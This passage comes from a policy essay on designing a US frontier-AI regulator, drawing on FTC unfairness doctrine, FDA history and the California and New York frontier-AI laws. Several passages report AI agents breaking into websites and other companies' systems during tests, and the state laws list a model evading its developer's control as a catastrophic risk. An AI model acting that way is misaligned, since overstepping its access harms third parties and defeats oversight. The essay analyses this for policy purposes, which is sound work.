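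In September 2024 the commission applied the test to Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant with a feature that drafted customer reviews. It accused the company of an unfair practice, alleging that users could generate large numbers of reviews with no regard for accuracy and that some had generated hundreds or thousands. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, after its membership had changed, the commission cancelled the settlement and explained why in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

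**Injury.** Shoppers who rely on fake reviews may waste money on bad products. But the commission had never alleged that anyone published a review written with Rytr, so in 2025 it concluded that the complaint did not meet the injury requirement.

Shoppers can hardly tell a convincing fake review from an honest one, so the avoidability condition favoured the original complaint. The commissioners who cancelled the settlement did not dispute this.

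**Benefits.** In 2024 the commission asserted that the feature had little or no legitimate use. A year later it said that an honest customer could use the feature for a first draft, as the complaint had acknowledged, and that nobody had offered evidence for weighing honest uses against dishonest ones.

A complaint must satisfy every condition, so the one against Rytr could fail on the first alone. If investigators had traced a thousand of the reviews to shops whose customers then bought worthless goods, the argument would have been about the benefits. Commissioners can still disagree under the test, but it confines their disagreement to stated questions of fact that a court can review.

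It is less clear how the test would handle an unlikely catastrophe. A model with a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster is not "likely" to cause one in the ordinary sense. The commission has sometimes acted on rare but grave harm. In 1984 it found that a tractor maker had acted unfairly by not warning farmers about a fuel hazard that had burned about a dozen people across more than a million tractors. But those accidents had already happened. An AI body meant to prevent the first disaster would need a test that covers severe but unlikely risks.

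### What courts would now make of "risks from frontier AI"

Congress would be taking a risk if it gave an AI regulator a mandate as broad as the FTC's in 1914, for example by instructing a commission to "regulate risks from frontier AI" with little other guidance. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* describes the latest ruling on agencies as one of a series that have weakened regulators, including their power to act on unclear statutes.

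The nondelegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand to others. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This standard is so lenient that the Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for granting too much discretion in only two cases, both in 1935. One of those laws let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries. The Court contrasted these codes with the FTC's ban on unfair methods of competition, which the commission applied to particular companies, on evidence and after a hearing. A vague standard is therefore legally safer if an agency applies it to individual cases than if the agency writes rules for a whole industry.

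The Court kept the lenient standard in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned charges that telephone companies pay to fund phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Challengers objected that Congress had set no limit on the amount. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, held that Congress had made its general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power clear enough, but noted that an agency with more power needs more guidance. The three dissenting justices would have applied a stricter standard.

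A law that gave the commission power over a large industry to address "risks from frontier AI" would be open to legal challenge if it didn't specify how much risk is too much or what to weigh against safety. Without listing hazards, Congress could give the commission more guidance than the FTC had for its first eighty years. It could define frontier AI, direct the commission to prevent death, serious injury and large-scale disruption, and require it to consider the likelihood and severity of each harm and the model's benefits.

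Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used clause to shift electricity generation away from coal. A court might let the AI commission require developers to report dangerous test results. But if the commission banned all training runs above a certain size, or limited the use of AI to protect jobs, judges would ask where Congress had authorised this, and the four words would be a weak answer. An explicit statutory power to issue stop orders or require licences would be a much stronger one. The doctrine therefore gives legislators more reason to spell out the commission's powers than the hazards it covers.

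Judges also decide what the words mean. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court ended a forty-year practice in which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A judge would now decide for herself whether "risks" includes a model that deceives its operators, or whether "frontier" covers a small model that a company trained on a larger one's answers. In August 2024, nearly 110 years after Congress created the FTC, a federal judge in Texas struck down its ban on most noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a rival. She concluded that Congress had never let the commission make such rules about competition. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

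The *Loper Bright* majority recognized that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion to define a term. Congress could cover "any risk from a frontier model that the commission determines by rule to be serious". But a grant that broad needs standards to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. The FTC's test is a useful precedent because Congress specified the questions the commissioners must answer without listing the practices they can prohibit.

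The remaining limit concerns who controls the commissioners. Under the FTC Act, the President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without claiming any of these, and she sued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June 2026 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the President's power must answer to him, because only then is the President accountable to the people, as Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* reports.

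Congress could still set up the independent oversight body that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, with several members and strict qualifications, but the President could probably dismiss any member who refused to approve a model or drop a case. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts accepted that some offices have no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. A body that only tests models and publishes the results might also count as having no executive power, but one that grants licences almost certainly would not.

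This changes the argument about accountability, because voters will know whom to blame for a decision. That answers a standard complaint about independent agencies. It may also help a broad mandate in court, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately in *Consumers' Research* that broad delegations to independent agencies raise a harder problem than delegations to officials the President controls. However, the meaning of "risks from frontier AI" could change after each election. A closed list would prevent a President from extending the mandate, though he could still decline to enforce it.

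### The commission's AI cases

The FTC did not need a new law to act on AI. In September 2024 it announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply, and Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that three of them involved an old kind of fraud, the deceptive business opportunity. Another of the five, DoNotPay, had promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one. The commission later ordered Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, to stop making accuracy claims it could not support. These cases concerned whether a company told the truth about its product. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chairman in 2025, supported the DoNotPay and Workado actions but had opposed the Rytr case from the start.

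The reversal came partly from the White House, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the commission to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr order was the first to be set aside as a result, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported that only two of the commission's five seats were filled by then, both by Republicans. Ferguson's legal objections predated the plan, so a Republican majority might well have dropped the case anyway, but the two commissioners also cited the burden on innovation. The presidential plan gave the FTC a milder version of the duty to promote industry that the Atomic Energy Commission had by statute.

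The reversal also shows that the unfairness standard can do little about misuse. Ferguson had argued that the theory against Rytr would also condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters, since someone might use their products to write a false advertisement. On that view, the commission could not act against a general-purpose model merely because a user might ask it for help with a pathogen. It would need evidence that the developer knew, or had reason to know, of a user's illegal purpose, or that the model was already injuring people.

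Ferguson's commission was bolder on 1 July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement under which AI developers would probably be deceiving consumers if they steered a model's answers towards undisclosed goals other than accuracy. Techdirt's article objects that the commission identified no deceived consumer, and that the theory would let officials police opinions. In 2004, by contrast, an earlier chairman declined to challenge Fox News's "Fair and Balanced" slogan because the commission would have had to judge the news itself. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, asked the commission to return to its core work of protecting consumers.

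This is better evidence of mission creep than the children's advertising plan, because judging the accuracy of a chatbot's political answers is much further from stopping false advertisements. However, when the commission proposed in August to treat undisclosed personalised pricing as deceptive, it conceded that it lacked the authority to ban the practice, as the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) reports. In October it used a separate power to compel reports for a study, ordering nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

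### The investigation of AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyse safety incidents. The investigation followed reports since July that AI agents had broken into websites and other companies' systems during tests. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Reuters described it as the first official American enforcement action over rogue AI agents.

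In mid-October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each at least 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to a spokesperson cited in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), people at other AI companies had received similar demands. When Infobae reported on 4 November, the commission had not announced formal action against either company or set a date for the testimony.

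A clause that Congress last widened in 1938 thus let the commission start investigating within months of an event that nobody had listed. The commission doesn't have to decide whether an agent escaped its developer's control, because the law concerns the company's conduct. Ferguson said that logs showed the systems following instructions, and that developers who give such instructions should be liable for the damage. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, investigators are asking whether the companies took reasonable precautions. The commission has for years asked the same question of businesses that failed to secure customers' data.

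To win an unfairness claim, though, the commission would have to show substantial injury to consumers. A break-in at another company's servers might not qualify unless it exposed users' data or disrupted a service people relied on. The request for marketing material suggests the commission could also claim that the companies misled customers about safety. Any order would also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the commission had not specified what the laboratory must do. An order to make AI agents reasonably safe could fail for the same reason.

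## The Food and Drug Administration and the growth of a narrow mandate

Congress gave the FTC its open-ended mandate in a single act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States, gained its powers in instalments over more than a century. Its history is therefore a good test of the narrow-first strategy, which is supposed to work in four steps:

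1. The legislature passes a small mandate that few people oppose.
2. The new body hires staff, gathers data and earns trust.
3. An event exposes a harm that the mandate does not cover.
4. The legislature widens the mandate, drawing on what the staff have learned.

The FDA's original mandate was narrow mainly in its powers. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered food and medicine sold across state lines, but it banned only adulteration and false labelling, and officials could act only once a product was on the market. By contrast, Romney's plan for AI covered few hazards but included a strong power to block a release.

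### The 1906 Act and its first gap

The agency had staff and data before it had a mandate. According to *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels*, by the agency's historian (Janssen, 1981), chemists in the Department of Agriculture had been analysing food since 1862. From 1902 their chief, Harvey Wiley, fed volunteers measured doses of preservatives such as borax and formaldehyde to test whether they were harmful, and newspapers made his "Poison Squad" famous. Many food companies also wanted a federal law, because state rules differed so much that one packer complained of having to manufacture differently for each state. Distillers and makers of patent medicines resisted until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* horrified readers with its account of Chicago's meat-packing plants.

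In 1910 the government seized a worthless product called Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the Act banned false statements about a medicine's ingredients or identity, but not false claims that it worked. The chemists' enforcement had exposed this gap, and in 1912 Congress responded with the Sherley Amendment, which outlawed false claims of a cure if the seller intended to defraud the buyer.

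The repair took one year and did not work well, because prosecutors had to prove that a seller knew his product was useless. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes the case of Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman who sold Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found in his favour. This weakness lasted 26 years, during which successive administrations ignored the agency's own criticism of the Act, as opponents of the narrow-first strategy would predict.

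### The elixir deaths and the law of 1938

In 1933 Walter Campbell, one of the agency's first 28 inspectors and now its head, told an adviser to President Roosevelt how weak the law was. Roosevelt authorised the drafting of a new one the same day. David Cavers, a law professor who helped to write it, recalls that most of the ideas came from FDA officials, who knew from experience where the old law failed (Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*). The drafters did not propose a licensing system. Cavers thought one would protect consumers much better, but that Congress would never have passed it and the science might not have supported it.

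Officials could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so they assembled an exhibition of products that the 1906 Act had failed to stop. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, lists among them an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, a tonic containing radium, and Banbar. Ruth Lamb, an agency employee, turned the material into a book that won over many women's groups, according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (2018).

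The bill still took five years to pass. Makers of patent medicines fought the agency's power to seize a product in several places at once, and apple growers fought its limits on lead and arsenic residues. The FTC wanted to keep control of advertising. In 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have let the FDA police health-related advertising, and the bill died for that session. Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, said that in 23 years he had seen nobody lobby harder than the FTC's members. The Wheeler–Lea amendment of 1938, which extended the FTC's mandate to consumers, also settled this dispute in the FTC's favour. A narrow body that tries to expand its mandate may thus face opposition from another agency as well as from an industry.

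In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug against streptococcal infections, in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company's pharmacist checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 107 people by the FDA's count, many of them children. The agency assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to recovering the product, and they retrieved about 234 of the 240 gallons. It had legal grounds to act only because the label was false, since an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one did not.

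Cavers points out that the bills Congress had been considering since 1933 might not have prevented the deaths, because they would only have made it easier to seize the drug afterwards. The bill's sponsors then added a clause requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938, about seven months after the Senate demanded an account of the deaths.

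It is less certain how much the disaster also sped up the rest of the law. According to the FDA's history, the public outcry pushed the bill through Congress. Ballentine (1981) concludes more cautiously in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that most of the arguments were over by 1937 and that the deaths hastened final passage. Cavers, writing within months of the vote, thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass. He linked the deaths directly only to the new clause and described apple growers still winning concessions in June 1938.

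Under the clause, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not act on its application in time. Congress did not require explicit approval until 1962. S. 5616, Romney's bill of December 2024, has the same weakness as the original clause.

### Thalidomide and the proof that medicines work

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959. He mainly wanted lower prices, but his hearings also revealed how little evidence companies had that their medicines worked. Meanwhile, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, was using the safety power of 1938 to withhold approval from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad whose mothers had taken it. The company seeking approval had distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients without the agency's knowledge, and the FDA linked it to deformities in 17 American births.

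Kefauver then reintroduced his bill with provisions that FDA staff had drafted to prevent another such disaster. Both chambers passed it unanimously on 2 October 1962. Congress would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide, according to the introduction to an interview with Winton Rankin, a senior FDA official at the time, published by the National Library of Medicine.

The law's best-known provision required companies to prove that every new medicine worked. That did not address the thalidomide case, in which the drug was dangerous and the existing safety review had kept it off the general market. Congress also tightened the rules on experimental drugs, which the case had shown to be loose. The requirement to prove that drugs worked came out of Kefauver's hearings, though Congress dropped most of the price controls he had proposed. A disaster can therefore help pass a proposal that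 someone has prepared for other reasons. An agency with experienced staff is more likely to have such a proposal ready, which is the best evidence in this history for starting with a narrow mandate.

### Growth without a disaster

The FDA also gained powers that no single catastrophe had prompted. In 1949 its commissioner, Paul Dunbar, took the problem of untested chemicals in food to a friend in Congress, Frank Keefe. A House committee held hearings for two years, and new laws on pesticides, food additives and colourings followed in 1954, 1958 and 1960. In 1974 the agency created a bureau for medical devices, two years before Congress required makers of the most critical devices to prove them safe and effective.

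Congress sometimes widened the mandate in ways the agency did not want. The FDA at first opposed a clause in the additive laws that forbade it to approve any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Because the rule allowed no exceptions, it applied to ever smaller traces as detection limits improved from about ten parts per million in the 1940s to parts per trillion by 1981.

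The agency's funding also lagged behind its legal authority. Janssen reports that its staff and budget were about the same in the early 1950s as in 1938, although the new law had greatly increased its work. Both grew only after an outside committee recommended at least tripling the agency's funds. The budget rose from $5 million in 1955 to more than $320 million in 1980, and the staff from under 1,000 to over 7,000. The agency also lost some responsibilities during this period, when Congress and the executive branch moved the policing of drug abuse to the Justice Department in 1968 and household product safety to a new commission in 1972.

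### Supplements and tobacco

In 1994 Congress reduced the FDA's reach under pressure from the supplement industry and its many loyal customers, despite the agency's 88 years of expertise. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act classed vitamins, herbs and similar products as a kind of food, so their makers do not have to prove that they are safe or effective before selling them. To take a product off the market, the FDA generally has to show that it poses a significant or unreasonable risk. This left supplements in much the same position as medicines before 1938. The agency proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant linked to heart attacks and strokes, in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004.

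In 1996 the FDA tried to widen its own mandate by declaring that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, and it issued rules to keep cigarettes from children. The Supreme Court rejected this by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The majority reasoned that if the drug law covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, but Congress had repeatedly regulated them without banning them. The ruling was an early example of what became the major questions doctrine.

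Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, according to FDAAA's *History of FDA*, but did not let it ban cigarettes outright. The Court had acknowledged in its 2000 ruling that tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. At that rate, more than 3.5 million people died in the nine years before Congress acted, whereas in 1938 it had responded to 107 deaths within a year.

| Gap in the FDA's mandate | In place since | What drew attention to it | Repair | Years from attention to repair |
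|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that a medicine works | 1906 | Johnson ruling, 1911 | 1912 | 1 |
| Need to prove intent to defraud | 1912 | Campbell's request, 1933 | 1938 | 5 |
| No safety review before sale | 1906 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 1938 | 1 |
| Untested chemicals in food | 1906 | Dunbar's approach to Congress, 1949 | 1954–1960 | 5–11 |
| No proof that new drugs work | 1906 | Kefauver's inquiry, 1959; thalidomide, 1961 | 1962 | 3 from the inquiry, 1 from thalidomide |
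| Tobacco | 1906 | Supreme Court ruling, 2000 | 2009 | 9 |

The table flatters the narrow-first strategy, because it includes only gaps that Congress eventually closed.

### Whether harms from AI would lead to wider mandates

Congress acted quickly in 1938 and 1962 but slowly on tobacco, a difference that the number of deaths does not explain. Both quick reforms followed sudden injuries that doctors could trace to one product, and neither product had millions of committed users. Elixir Sulfanilamide came from one company, and the deformities caused by thalidomide were otherwise so rare that clusters stood out. Smoking kills people decades later, through diseases that non-smokers also get. Banbar's victims died of diabetes, so a jury could doubt that the medicine was to blame.

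An attack with a biological weapon made with a model's help would be visible, but harder to attribute to the model. The developer could dispute how much the model had added to the baseline risk that S. 5616 tried to measure. Its records of the conversations might settle the dispute, but it would have none if the attacker had run a freely downloadable model on his own computer.

Loss of control might be easier to trace. Investigators had logs of what OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody died. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a series of such near misses and urges the government not to wait until Americans are harmed. Thalidomide gives some hope that a near miss can be enough to make Congress act, because it did so even though most of the drug's victims lived abroad.

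Other harms from AI resemble tobacco or Banbar. A hiring system that unfairly rejects one applicant in fifty leaves no obvious victim, since applicants rarely know why they were turned down. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that the people affected by an AI system are often not its users and may not be told about it. A body whose mandate grows only after scandals would probably gain powers over weapons before powers over discrimination, regardless of how much harm each did.

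The legislature also needs time to respond. The FDA could collect most of the elixir from chemists' shops and doctors, but nobody can recall a model once its weights have spread to thousands of computers. Repairs that took five to eleven years were fast enough for food additives, which changed slowly. And the strategy works only if the first disaster is small enough to learn from. A hundred poisonings led to a better law, but an engineered pandemic might kill millions before Congress could vote. This is a reason to include the worst hazards at the start, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged Romney and his colleagues to do, and leave the less severe ones to later amendments.

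### The FDA as a model for AI

Andrew Tutt, in a proposal for an "FDA for algorithms" that the AI Now Institute quotes, argues that legislators could study the FDA's crises to avoid repeating them. By this reasoning, an AI regulator should start with the powers the FDA gained in 1962, without waiting for disasters to prompt them. More recently, in October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for an FDA-style approval process (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

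The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, convened former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to consider the comparison with the FDA, and took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. The main lesson it drew is that requiring approval before sale produces knowledge. Companies learned much more about how medicines work because they could not sell them without evidence, and the FDA published much of what it learned. The institute also finds that the agency's influence drops sharply once a product is on sale, which weighs against laws that apply only after an AI system has been released.

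Like Guha and colleagues, however, the institute thinks regulators can judge a finished application more easily than the general-purpose model underneath it. It suggests that financial regulation, which monitors risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for such models. A drug trial depends on an agreed end point, such as whether a tumour shrinks, and "safe for every use" is not an end point of that kind. A threat-specific mandate partly solves this problem, since each listed harm suggests its own end point. A body with a general-purpose mandate would have to choose the end points itself, and testing for those would leave other dangers untested.

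Drug approval also weighs benefits against harms, while AI policy has concentrated on harms. A drug that damages the heart may be worth approving for a fatal cancer but not for a headache. A frontier model has no single use to weigh against its risks, so an AI body would have to decide whether help with ordinary programming justifies a slightly higher risk of cyberattacks. AI Now wants developers to produce evidence of benefits before regulators accept that trade-off. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) also draws on the FDA for oversight of the underlying models, and AI Now quotes the report's praise for an agency that follows a product from design to use.

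Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics quoted by AI Now, call an FDA for algorithms a recipe for technological stagnation. The FDA's history gives the complaint some support. Companies and patients criticised its reviews as slow for years, until Congress let it charge drug companies fees in 1992 and it increased its reviewing staff by 60 percent. But because of the fees, the FDA now has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews. AI Now also acknowledges that regulatory hurdles have hindered competition among drug makers and that officials still move between the agency and the industry. These problems are reasons to design an oversight body's funding and conflict-of-interest rules carefully, whether or not its mandate lists specific threats.

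Some supporters of approval want to build capacity first. *Certified Safe* (2024) advocates approval regulation for frontier AI, but recommends preparatory steps before regulators apply it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a privately run standards body that AI companies would fund and the government would oversee. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would initially submit models voluntarily for tests of cyber, biological and deception risks, and the tests would become compulsory once they proved reliable. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

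Hassabis would give the body a narrow mandate first, then widen its powers because of a successful test rather than a disaster. The closest precedent is the FDA's campaign on food chemicals, which succeeded without a catastrophe but took eleven years from Dunbar's first approach to the last of the three laws. Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within "a few short years".

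## State laws in California, New York and Illinois that define catastrophe by a list

California, New York and Illinois had already passed laws on frontier AI by July 2026, when Hassabis and Amodei were proposing different kinds of national body. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three use the same closed list of catastrophic risks.

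California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, whose list ended in a catch-all clause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Supporters of narrow mandates can cite the two bills as evidence that a shorter list is easier to enact.

### SB 1047 and its catch-all clause

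SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". According to the full text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), from an online archive of AI legislation, the term had four entries:

1. the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
2. mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
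3. harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence
4. "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity

The fourth entry is the catch-all clause, which made the mandate a hybrid. Suppose an electricity company lets a model balance its grid, and the model makes a mistake that blacks out the state for a week and kills 200 people. The first three entries don't apply, because nobody built a weapon or attacked anything and the mistake would not be a crime. The fourth probably does, because it requires the harm to be as severe as the others but doesn't require it to be of the same kind. The clause probably wouldn't cover mass unemployment, which would be hard to describe as a harm to public safety and security. A court might also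 have read the clause narrowly, although the bill instructed judges to interpret it liberally.

A reader commenting on *Guide to SB 1047*, an online explainer, objected that the clause was elastic enough to give California a veto over every frontier model in the country. The objection has some force because of the duties attached to the clause. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything but training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would therefore have had to guard against dangers that nobody had named. The same clause would have burdened them much less in a law that only required them to file reports.

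The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of those models. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down completely. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The state attorney general could have sued for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

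SB 1047 would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure, and for members from the industry and the open-source community. The board would have had the power to approve or reject another agency's rules on audits and computing thresholds, but not to license a model or stop a release. To stop a release, the attorney general would have had to go to court.

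### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The catch-all clause was in the bill from early on. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a draft lists "other comparably severe threats", and similar wording remained when the Assembly passed the bill in August 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to cover, and did not mention the clause or complain that the list of harms was too long. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also thought the bill did not account for how people use a model, since it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were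 developing.

Acting on the first reason would extend the law to more models, while acting on the second would exempt harmless uses of large ones. According to Fortune (2024), Newsom thought the bill was too broad and wanted a law focused on AI in high-risk settings. He also noted that he had recently signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI, which suggests some preference for specific laws. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

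Newsom's veto message was a public justification and may not give all his reasons. He began it by pointing out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom asked a group of researchers to help design new rules. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047.

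### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53 has neither the board nor the catch-all clause. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

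- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a person did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evade the control of its developer or user

| Part of the mandate | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered | Three kinds of harm and a catch-all clause | Three kinds of conduct by a model |
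| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for most entries, $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Coverage trigger | 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million | 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Moment | From before training | Mainly at release, with reports on internal use |
| Body | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing Office of Emergency Services |
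| Powers | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, audits, damages | Compulsory publication and reporting, with fines of up to $1 million |

The new list adds loss of control, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had urged Romney and his colleagues to include, but drops cyberattacks that a person directs. SB 53 therefore doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model's instructions to disable a city's water supply and supervises the model at every step, although this is one of the most familiar worries about frontier models. It also wouldn't cover the blackout that killed 200 people, because the model in that example did not commit a crime or escape anyone's control.

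SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A company above the revenue threshold must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The company decides which capabilities are dangerous enough to require safeguards.

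The attorney general can seek a fine if a company violates its own framework, makes a misleading statement or fails to report an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that meets the threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic information and report incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers.

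### Whether the shorter list made the difference

The legislature passed both bills, so the comparison is weak evidence about what legislators will accept. In the 80-member Assembly, 48 members voted for SB 1047 (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), and a year later 59 voted for SB 53 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). SB 53 may have won the eleven extra votes because it had no catch-all clause, but its lighter duties may equally explain them.

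According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 through amendments that merged its definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk, exempted some risks, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

Newsom's objections to the trigger in the bill he vetoed in 2024 do not explain why he signed SB 53, because they apply to SB 53 too. SB 53 still relies on the 10^26 threshold he had criticised, and most of its duties depend on revenue, which measures a company's size rather than the danger of its model. It also applies the same way whether a customer uses the model in a hospital or a game. Legislators conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that California might then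 need another law.

SB 53's lighter duties are a better explanation. The law does not impose liability for damages, ban risky releases, or require developers to be able to shut a model down. According to the findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to publish and keep promises they were making anyway. Newsom also had the expert report he had asked for. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

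The two California bills are decent evidence that governors sign disclosure laws more readily than liability laws, but they offer little support for the claim that a list of threats is easier to pass than a broad mandate. A fair test of that claim would compare two bills with the same duties and different lists, and California never had such a pair. Federal proposals with lists and with broad mandates both failed in 2023 and 2024, so they don't settle the question either.

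### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, came closer to arguing for a specific mandate. When she signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had agreed to amend the act to match California's law. The State Senate passed the amendments by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

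Her memorandum shows that one governor wanted precision before a law took effect, but she was writing about the duties on companies, which the negotiators also softened. The legislature had wanted fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The final limits are $1 million and $3 million.

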